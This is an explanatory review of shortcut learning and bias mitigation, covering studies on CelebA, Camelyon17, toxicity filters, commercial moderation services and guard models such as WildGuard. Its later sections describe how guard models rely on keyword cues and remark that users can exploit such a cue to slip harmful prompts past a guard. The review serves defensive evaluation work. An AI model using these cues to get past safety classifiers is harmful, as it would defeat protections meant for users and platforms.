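In Khani and Liang's experiment with pairs of digits, the full model was right on 96.6% of pairs with matching digits and 53.4% of the others. The core model, which doesn't receive the cue, was right on 94.8% and 64.1%. Removing the cue therefore costs $L = 1.8$ points on matching pairs and gains $G = 10.7$ points on the rest. If matching pairs make up a share $m$ of all cases, the core model has the higher average accuracy when $G(1-m) > Lm$, or

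$$m < \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{10.7}{12.5} \approx 0.86.$$

| Share of matching pairs | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| 90% (training data) | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 67.2% |

If the share of matching pairs falls by five percentage points, the core model moves slightly ahead. The self-trained version of the core model, which scored 96.2% and 56.7%, has the highest average of the three when the share is between about 84% and 89%.

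Some errors may also be more harmful than others. With the training mix of pairs, the core model is the better choice if an error on a mismatched pair is at least 1.5 times as harmful as an error on a matching one. If only 1% of pairs are mismatched, it has to be about 17 times as harmful.

These calculations assume that accuracy within each group stays the same when the mix of groups changes. That may not hold at a new hospital, for example, where the scans may be harder to read in every group. The developer also needs to estimate the future mix. If the estimate is wrong, correcting the model takes less computation with last-layer retraining, because only the final layer has to be refitted.

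### Seven methods on the same faces

The size of the loss also depends on the method. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) trained the same type of network on CelebA with standard training and with each of seven mitigation methods. They chose each method's settings by validation accuracy, counting all four groups equally.

Upweighting divides each example's loss by the size of its group. RUBi combines the main model's output with that of a bias-only model during training. Learning from failure (LfF) trains a second network to rely heavily on whatever is easiest to learn, then gives more weight to the examples this network gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, so that one dominant feature is less likely to keep the model from learning the others.

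The last column of the table shows an estimate of in-distribution accuracy, which is the average of the group results weighted by each group's share of the training set.

| Method | Dark-haired men | Blond men | Dark-haired women | Blond women | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.3% | 42.8% | 95.9% | 83.3% | 95.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 99.1% | 40.6% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
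| Adversarial training | 99.1% | 39.4% | 95.4% | 82.8% | 94.7% |
| RUBi | 96.6% | 68.9% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 96.4% | 73.3% | 88.0% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.2% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| LfF | 96.0% | 46.1% | 90.4% | 80.0% | 90.9% |
| Upweighting | 89.3% | 77.8% | 87.4% | 95.0% | 89.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training changed little. Group DRO nearly doubled accuracy for blond men, but they make up less than 1% of the data. In a sample of 10,000 people with CelebA's group proportions, it correctly classifies 32 more blond men and 124 more blond women than standard training. It also misclassifies 333 more dark-haired men and 220 more dark-haired women.

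The gain for blond women suggests that the model became more likely to label anyone blond. Group DRO probably encourages this by giving blond people more influence than their 15% share of the data would give them. Some of the gain for blond men may therefore have nothing to do with gender. But the accuracy gap between blond women and blond men shrank from 40.5 to 12.1 points, which suggests that the model also relied less on gender.

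Of the methods with large gains, RUBi lowered average accuracy the least. It raised accuracy for blond men by 26 points and lowered the weighted average by 0.8. But these results come from one run per method, and tuning and network size also affect accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model with strong L2 regularisation had higher average accuracy (93.5%) and worst-group accuracy (86.7%) than the one here.

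Sometimes a loss of accuracy brings no benefit. Shrestha and colleagues also built Biased MNIST, in which seven cues, including the digit's colour and the background's texture, each match the digit in 70% of training images. On test images with random cues, standard training reached 42.0% accuracy, while Group DRO averaged 27.2% when it was given one cue at a time. When that cue was the digit's colour, Group DRO was less accurate than standard training both on images where the colour matched (45.7% against 74.6%) and on images where it didn't (20.1% against 38.7%), so it would be the worse choice for any mix of the two groups.

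Only LfF clearly beat standard training on this dataset, with 56.6%, although it was one of the worst methods on CelebA. So a developer can't assume that a method that worked well on one dataset will work well on another.

### Keeping features that don't cause the outcome

Some features that look suspect are worth keeping. In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models that used every available feature did at least as well as models that used only causal ones. However, some of the causal sets were very small, and in 7 of the tasks, models restricted to causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.

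Nastl and Hardt therefore also tested a broader set of features for each task, which included those that could plausibly influence the outcome. For diabetes, the broader set has 17 features, including obesity, which can both contribute to diabetes and result from its treatment. The broader sets did better than the strictly causal ones but no better than all the features. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped about as much between populations with the broader set as with all features.

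Even features that are consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, improved accuracy on the new population when added to the causal features. This was true in all five tasks that had such features. On their own, these features predicted no better than always choosing the most common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the new population.

Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy on new data, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of the student's success.

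One explanation they offer is that the new populations may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. A shortcut breaks this condition because the cue's relationship to the label changes between populations.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, propose another explanation, based on hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome. Suppose household wealth affects diet and disease but isn't in the data. Car ownership doesn't cause the disease, but it gives the model some information about wealth, which helps when the model moves to a richer or poorer region. Their comparison gives accuracy on the original and then the new population:

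| Model | Causal features | Broader set | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 73.5% | 78.4% / 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |

For boosted trees, the extra features improved accuracy on both the original population and the new one, so there was no trade-off. The neural network had a small trade-off, as the last group of features raised its accuracy by 1.7 points on the original population and lowered it by 0.5 points on the new one. Group DRO did worse on both populations when it received all the features.

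A non-causal feature is therefore worth keeping if its relationship to the outcome is likely to hold in the new setting, as it might for car ownership.

### When validation data favours the wrong model

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on a validation set from the same source as the training data. In the digit example, they would choose the full model for its lead of about half a point and discard a model that is 10.7 points better on mismatched pairs.

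This method works if the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also do best on other distributions, a pattern that several large studies had found to be common. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours, where the test images come from a different hospital than the training images.

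The experiment used ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. Retraining each network's final layer with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new hospital. Most of this variation came from the number of passes, so the choice of when to stop training matters.

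The 1,000 classifiers covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy, so Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to respond to different features. In this larger set, as in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of paper abstracts from different years. Earlier studies may have missed such patterns by comparing only models that had finished training. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers from the tenth pass and pooled all ten networks, the pattern disappeared. They can't say how common inverse patterns are in practice.

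The two sets of results may differ because the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks were small. Teney and colleagues suggest that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together under mild shifts and move in opposite directions under severe ones, where more features become misleading. However, Nastl and Hardt also tuned their models on the original population, so they may have missed some of the more robust models.

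The loss may be avoidable even when the models that are more accurate on new data are less accurate on the original data. On Camelyon17, other methods that build in knowledge of the task have exceeded the best accuracies in Teney and colleagues' experiments on both the original and the new data. But without some data from the new setting, or at least a validation set with group labels, a developer can't tell which model to keep.

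In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied methods meant to shrink a training set while preserving average accuracy. On Waterbirds, models trained on different 10% subsets had similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Across ten datasets, choosing harder examples sometimes weakened the correlation between cue and label but didn't reliably make the trained model more robust.

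### Are the benchmarks more biased than real data?

The losses and gains in published comparisons also depend on how biased the test beds are. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured this in two ways. The magnitude of bias for a value $a$ of the cue, such as a water background, is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and their distribution among examples with that value:

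$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\Vert\,P(y \mid a)\big).$$

The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose cue value exceeds a threshold in magnitude. With two equally common labels and natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a cue that raises one label's share from 50% to 71%.

At that threshold, the prevalence was 100% in the benchmarks they examined, but 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal offenders, and 8% in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the web. For example, a skateboard in a COCO photograph suggests that the person is male, but few of the photographs contain one. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every bird has either a land or a water background, and both are strong cues.

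Kuang and colleagues then varied the bias in a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST. They tested LfF with and without their own modification, which scrambles the images that the bias-only network sees. The accuracies below are all for a test set in which colour and digit are unrelated.

| Bias in the training data | Standard training | LfF | LfF with scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
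| Strong but in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak and in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helped only when the bias was strong and widespread, as in the usual benchmarks. With no bias, it lowered accuracy by 24 points. The training and test data have the same distribution in that case, so the drop is a loss of in-distribution accuracy, and there was no shortcut for LfF to mitigate.

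The problem arises when most images contain no useful cue. The bias-only network then learns to recognise the digits themselves, and LfF gives less weight to ordinary images that the main model should learn from. Scrambling destroys the digits' shapes but keeps the colours, so the bias-only network can learn little except the cue. Scrambling works less well on harder tasks. On unbiased images from Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, standard training reached 67.9%, LfF 52.0% and LfF with scrambling 57.3%.

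The benchmarks probably overstate the benefit of such methods and understate how much accuracy they lose on typical data. But the experiment tested only methods that infer the bias without labels for the cue, and methods that use such labels may do better. The estimates for real data count only biases that someone has already identified, and even a cue in 8% of images can cause serious errors for the people in those images.

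### Combining a standard and a robust model

Confidence regularisation avoided the loss on MNLI by training one model on another's softened predictions. A more direct option is to keep both a standard model and a robust one. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combine them in two steps:

1. Rescale each model's scores until its average confidence on ordinary validation data equals its accuracy there.
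2. Average the two models' probabilities and choose the most probable label.

The first step, called calibration, stops an overconfident model from outvoting a more accurate one. Neither step needs data from the new setting.

How well the ensemble works depends on whether the cue is missing or misleading. Suppose the robust model gives a gull an 80% probability of being a waterbird. If the background is plain grey, the standard model might give 50%, so the average is 65% and the ensemble is right. If the gull is in a forest, the standard model might give only 5%, so the average is 42.5% and the ensemble is wrong, even though the robust model was right.

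Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two calibrated models whose outputs are independent once the label is known. If the cue is missing or weaker in the new data, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model. If the cue is reversed, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. The first two rows below are averages for 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new region. The last two rows cover Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments, where the cue is reversed in some groups.

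| Test data | Standard | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, original distribution | 88.7% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Natural shifts, new distribution | 65.2% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Reversed cues, original distribution | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Reversed cues, worst group | 60.9% | 83.2% | About 75% |

Under natural shifts, the ensemble removed the trade-off on average. But many of the robust models in those tests came from methods that don't target a known shortcut, such as training only a network's final layer. The datasets with reversed cues are closer to the usual shortcut problem, and on those the ensemble kept about two-thirds of the robust models' gain in worst-group accuracy.

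Its in-distribution results for these datasets are less clear than the average suggests. On CivilComments, the ensemble reached 91.4%, compared with 92.8% for the standard model and 86.3% for the robust one, so it recovered most of the loss. On MNLI, it recovered nearly all of a 1.4-point loss. On Waterbirds, the robust model was already more accurate than the standard one, probably because the test average doesn't reflect the mix of groups in the training data.

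Without calibration, average accuracy on shifted data across all 14 datasets fell from 74.7% to 73.1%. It fell further, to 72.1%, when Kumar and colleagues instead chose the two models' weights to maximise accuracy on ordinary validation data, although in-distribution accuracy was similar. Here too, tuning on ordinary data made a system less robust.

The ensemble needs about twice the computing power of a single model. Self-training produces one model and performed about as well on the three In-N-Out datasets, but it needs a large set of unlabelled examples. If a developer expects the cue to reverse and cares most about the worst group, the robust model alone is the better choice. It did about eight points better in these experiments.

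## What do these trade-offs mean for safety classifiers?

Safety classifiers label text as harmful or harmless. Websites use toxicity filters to screen comments, and chatbot developers use guard models to screen prompts and answers. A classifier can miss harmful text or raise a false alarm that blocks harmless text. If it treats certain words as signs of harm, making it rely on them less tends to prevent false alarms but cause misses. The strongest correction in one study more than doubled a guard model's misses, although other mitigations have had little measured effect on ordinary performance.

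### Identity terms in toxicity filters

Early toxicity filters gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then nearly 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

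They rebalanced the data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all of them harmless. For each overrepresented identity term, they added enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be shorter. For a control model, they added the same number of random passages instead. The second test set in the table contains 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into toxic and harmless templates.

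| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on identity templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Rebalanced | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Rebalancing barely changed performance on ordinary comments, and error rates became more even across identity terms. Dixon and colleagues measured this by adding up how far each term's false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, was from the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9. One model's sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51, so these figures are probably totals over the ten models trained on each dataset. In that case, the average deviation fell from about 15 to 10 percentage points.

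Automated debiasing did less well on tweets. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. They tried learned-mixin with two versions of the bias-only model. One counted only swear words, and the other also counted slurs and identity terms. They also trained ordinary models on a third of the data, using either a random sample or the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model to classify.

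| Training | Accuracy | False positives: tweets with identity terms | False positives: tweets with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Learned-mixin, all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

Learned-mixin prevented many false alarms on swearing but lowered accuracy by about four points. Swear words were strongly correlated with the toxic label and sometimes make a tweet offensive, so a model that discounts them loses useful information. Training on the hardest third of the training examples did not lower accuracy and reduced false alarms on identity terms, but it hardly helped with swearing.

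The two approaches also differed on a set of 3,000 sentences in which the toxic ones contain almost no swear words. Learned-mixin did better than standard training on this set but data filtering did not, and no model did well.

### When the labels are biased

In-distribution accuracy is less reliable when the test labels share the training labels' bias. Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in their test tweets. They also studied African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters often misclassify as offensive. If human raters make the same mistake, a model that reproduces their errors scores higher on the test set than one that labels the tweets correctly.

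Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets in this dialect that had been labelled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the translated tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

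| Training | F1 | False positives: African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3% | 16.8% |
| Learned-mixin, dialect | 92.3% | 16.1% |
| Hardest third | 92.6% | 13.7% |
| Relabelled data | 91.6% | 12.7% |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Relabelling lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but some of this drop may come from correct predictions that were counted as errors because the test labels were wrong.

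A separate set of tweets recorded the authors' race but had no toxicity labels. The standard model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. Relabelling narrowed this gap from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on biased ones, but warn against using GPT-3 translations in real systems.

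### Audits of moderation services

Commercial filters have shown similar problems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech. They also missed indirect hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

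So the same people can face both more false alarms and more misses. Raising the threshold, the score above which a filter flags a text, would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) audited four services to see whether they unfairly flag content from minority groups. One of its measures, demographic parity, compares the share of content flagged in each group, so by itself it can't separate false alarms from correct flags.

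Not every difference between filters reflects a shortcut. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. A platform that bans slurs in all contexts would want its filter to flag them even in positive sentences, so developers should settle the policy before deciding which cues are spurious.

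### Keywords in guard models

Guard models often learn from prompts written by language models, and such prompts tend to follow fixed patterns. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words in the training data of WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters, that could serve as shortcuts. They scored each word $w$ for each label $y$ by

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)},$$

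which is high for words that are both common and good predictors of the label. They then kept the 100 highest-scoring words for each label. Harm-associated words made up 34.4% of the words in harmful training prompts and 16.5% of those in harmless ones.

WildGuard flagged meaningless strings of harm-associated words more often than strings of random words, and more often as the strings grew longer. This shows that the words affect its classifications, but such strings are very different from real prompts. The next table gives results on six benchmarks of real or realistic prompts.

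| Test set | Harm-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmful prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 13.2% | 13.5% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 27.6% | 34.7% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26.3% | 24.7% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| ToxicChat | 23.8% | 30.5% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OR-Bench | 29.8% | 28.3% | 39.9% | 99.2% |

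WildGuard had its highest precision on XSTest, where the harmless prompts have a similar mix of words to WildGuard's training data. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the low precision elsewhere to unfamiliar wording. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because harmless prompts in WildGuardTest and the OpenAI set contain similar shares of harm-associated words, yet precision differs by 34 points between the two sets. WildGuard also doesn't simply count these words, since it caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest even though those prompts contain few of them.

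### Discounting the keywords

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard's output without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran the guard on the shuffled copy. If $f(X)$ is the guard's raw score for prompt $X$ and $\text{do}(X)$ is the shuffled copy, the corrected score is

$$f_{\text{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{do}(X)).$$

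CFI stands for counterfactual inference. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a positive score means "harmful", and a harmless question about a crime novel scores 0.5 while its shuffled copy scores 2. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1$, the corrected score is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, which removes the false alarm. But a harmful prompt with the same values would also get $-0.1$, and the guard would miss it. The correction removes evidence from the keywords without adding any about what the user wants.

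The results, averaged over the six benchmarks, follow this pattern:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Discounting harm-associated words: recall | Discounting harm-associated words: precision | Discounting safe-associated words: recall | Discounting safe-associated words: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 94.8% | 66.1% |
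| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |

At full strength, discounting harm-associated words raised precision by 5.8 points but lowered recall by 7.3 points, so the classifier missed 137 of every 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 64. Discounting safe-associated words reduced misses by 14 per 1,000 but lowered precision by 4.1 points.

A weaker correction gave a better trade-off between recall and precision. At $\alpha = 0.4$, recall fell by 1.4 points and precision rose by 2.3. The last increase in $\alpha$, from 0.8 to 1.0, lowered recall by another 2.8 points and raised precision by 1.1.

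These averages combine WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project as the training data, with five less familiar test sets, so they don't measure a loss of in-distribution accuracy. They also don't show whether the correction is better than raising the threshold, which would have the same two effects. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that weakening a shortcut isn't enough and that training must also encourage a guard to use the intended features. SCER applies the same principle by rewarding a model for using core features, but its tests did not include guard models.

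### A smaller trade-off

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a different shortcut. They studied guards that screen a chatbot's answers. In two public training sets, one kind of wording appeared almost only in answers labelled harmless, and it could cause a guard to miss harmful content elsewhere in the answer.

One study tested a mitigation on seven safety classifiers, or guards. It froze each guard's weights and trained an on/off switch for every attention head and neuron. The switches split these components into two groups, one trained to reproduce the guard's normal, correct behaviour and the other to reproduce the shortcut error. The study then permanently switched off the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. In the table, shortcut errors are harmful answers that a guard normally catches but misses when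 the wording that triggers the shortcut is present.

| Test set | Shortcut errors: before | Shortcut errors: after | Ordinary recall: before | Ordinary recall: after | Ordinary F1: before | Ordinary F1: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.4% | 3.4% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% | 76.7% | 79.2% |

Shortcut errors fell by about 79% on the first test set and 80% on the second, while F1 on ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Some of the guards also perform a second labelling task where the wording is informative. Their F1 on that task changed by at most 2.1 points, so they could still use the cue where it was relevant.

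Although F1 was stable, recall on WildGuardTest rose by five points, and the published figures imply that the guards' average precision fell from about 80% to 74%. The guards had become more likely to flag answers in general. Lowering the threshold would also make them flag more answers, and might prevent some of the shortcut errors. Results also varied between guards. One lost 3.2 points of recall on the first test set, and another lost 4.6 on the second.

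Better training data may prevent this shortcut from forming. Two other guards, trained on data with more varied harmless answers, had shortcut error rates of 4.9% and 5.6% on WildGuardTest before any mitigation. The three guards trained on the unbalanced sets had rates of 16% to 38%. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports using varied data but doesn't isolate its effect.

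### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest checks whether a guard flags harmless questions, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", because they contain words that often appear in harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a guard that learns to compare a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt. It flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones.

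This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a keyword shortcut. WildGuard also did well on XSTest, even though its score on other tests depended on keywords. LR-GUARD's false-positive rate was much higher on one of the three other test sets:

| Test set | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (same source as training data) | 6.1% | 13.4% | 91.7% |
| ToxicChat | 5.3% | 9.4% | 56.6% |
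| Aegis 2.0 | 40.1% | 6.0% | 73.3% |

The high false-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 could come from unfamiliar wording or a different definition of harm. Precision alone can mislead. In the table, it was 17 points higher on Aegis 2.0 than on ToxicChat, even though the guard's false-positive rate was more than seven times as high. The figures imply that about 54% of the Aegis prompts are harmful, compared with 7% in ToxicChat. When harmful prompts are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each correct one.

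### Evaluating a guard when harmful prompts are rare

Most of the direct evidence on mitigating shortcuts in guard models comes from two studies. One applied a correction to a single guard's output, and the other switched off components in seven guards. Neither retrained a guard with group DRO, down-weighting or a similar method, so the likely effect of those methods on guards has to be inferred from other classifiers. On CivilComments, for example, these methods usually lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points.

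Average accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a mitigation. Harmful prompts are probably much rarer in most services than in a benchmark, and this difference can change which of two guards is more accurate. Suppose a mitigation lowers recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, as in WildGuard's strongest correction, and lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 3.5% (invented figures). The table compares a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful, with a service that receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful.

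| | Benchmark: before | Benchmark: after | Service: before | Service: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 64 | 137 | 64 | 137 |
| False alarms | 50 | 35 | 49,950 | 34,965 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 91.4% | 95.0% | 96.5% |

The mitigation lowers accuracy by 2.9 points on the benchmark and raises it by 1.5 points in the service, even though it lets through twice as many harmful prompts in both. A guard that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in the service.

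In the service, the mitigation prevents about 205 false alarms for every additional miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 205 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true for mild insults, but probably not for help with a serious crime. A developer may therefore want different settings for different kinds of harm.

The harm also depends on what a website does with flagged text. Dixon and colleagues point out that a filter biased against the word "gay" makes the topic harder to discuss if the website deletes flagged comments. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest-scoring ones, the same bias would get comments containing the word published sooner.

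### Resetting thresholds and checking groups

A mitigation usually changes the scores a classifier gives, so the classifier's old threshold may no longer be suitable. Dixon and colleagues set each model's threshold where its false-positive and miss rates on ordinary comments were equal. For a guard, it may be more useful to set the original and mitigated versions to flag the same share of ordinary harmless prompts, then compare their misses on ordinary and shifted data. This would show whether the mitigated guard separates harmful from harmless text better or is merely stricter or more lenient.

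One threshold may still not suit every group. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". Within each group, the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.93. But all comments with "short" get higher scores, so some harmless ones score above toxic comments from the other groups, and the AUC for all comments together is only 0.79. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed further measures that compare groups' score distributions without fixing a threshold.

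An average over groups can also hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. Ravuru and Srivastava trained toxicity filters on CivilComments with product of experts, using cues found either by their language model or by one of three simpler methods. They divided the comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities. The filter that used the language model's cues was more accurate than the average of the other three on all eight harmless groups, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on all eight toxic groups, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over all 16 groups, the four filters' accuracies were within 0.6 points of one another.

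All four of these filters were debiased, so this result doesn't measure the effect of debiasing. It does resemble the change Khani and Liang saw when they removed identity terms and got fewer false alarms on comments containing "gay" but more misses. Reporting false alarms and misses separately for each group would reveal such a change.

### Testing for shortcuts that grow stronger

Mitigating one shortcut can strengthen another, as happened on UrbanCars and in tests of down-weighting methods with planted cues. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this can also happen in a toxicity filter. When learned-mixin targeted only swear words, false alarms on harmless tweets with identity terms rose from 10.2% under standard training to 14.0%. When it also targeted identity terms, the rate was 11.2%.

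So far, this risk has only been inferred for guard models. Feng and colleagues showed that their method worked on further datasets, but always against the same kind of cue. A broader evaluation would measure a guard's response to several suspected cues before and after mitigation, including some that the mitigation did not target. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for finding cues and editing them out of text, could supply some of these tests, but it would miss cues such as tone because it can find only patterns that a simple program can detect.

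A safety classifier also faces users who look for its weaknesses. A cue that misleads it in one ordinary prompt in 1,000 has little effect on average accuracy, but someone who discovers the cue can put it in every prompt. Worst-group accuracy is more informative than the average for harmful prompts, because the people sending them can write prompts that fall in the group where the classifier is least accurate.

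Developers should repeat these tests whenever they update a guard. If guards still encode the cue, as other debiased models do, further training on new data could restore a shortcut that an earlier mitigation suppressed.
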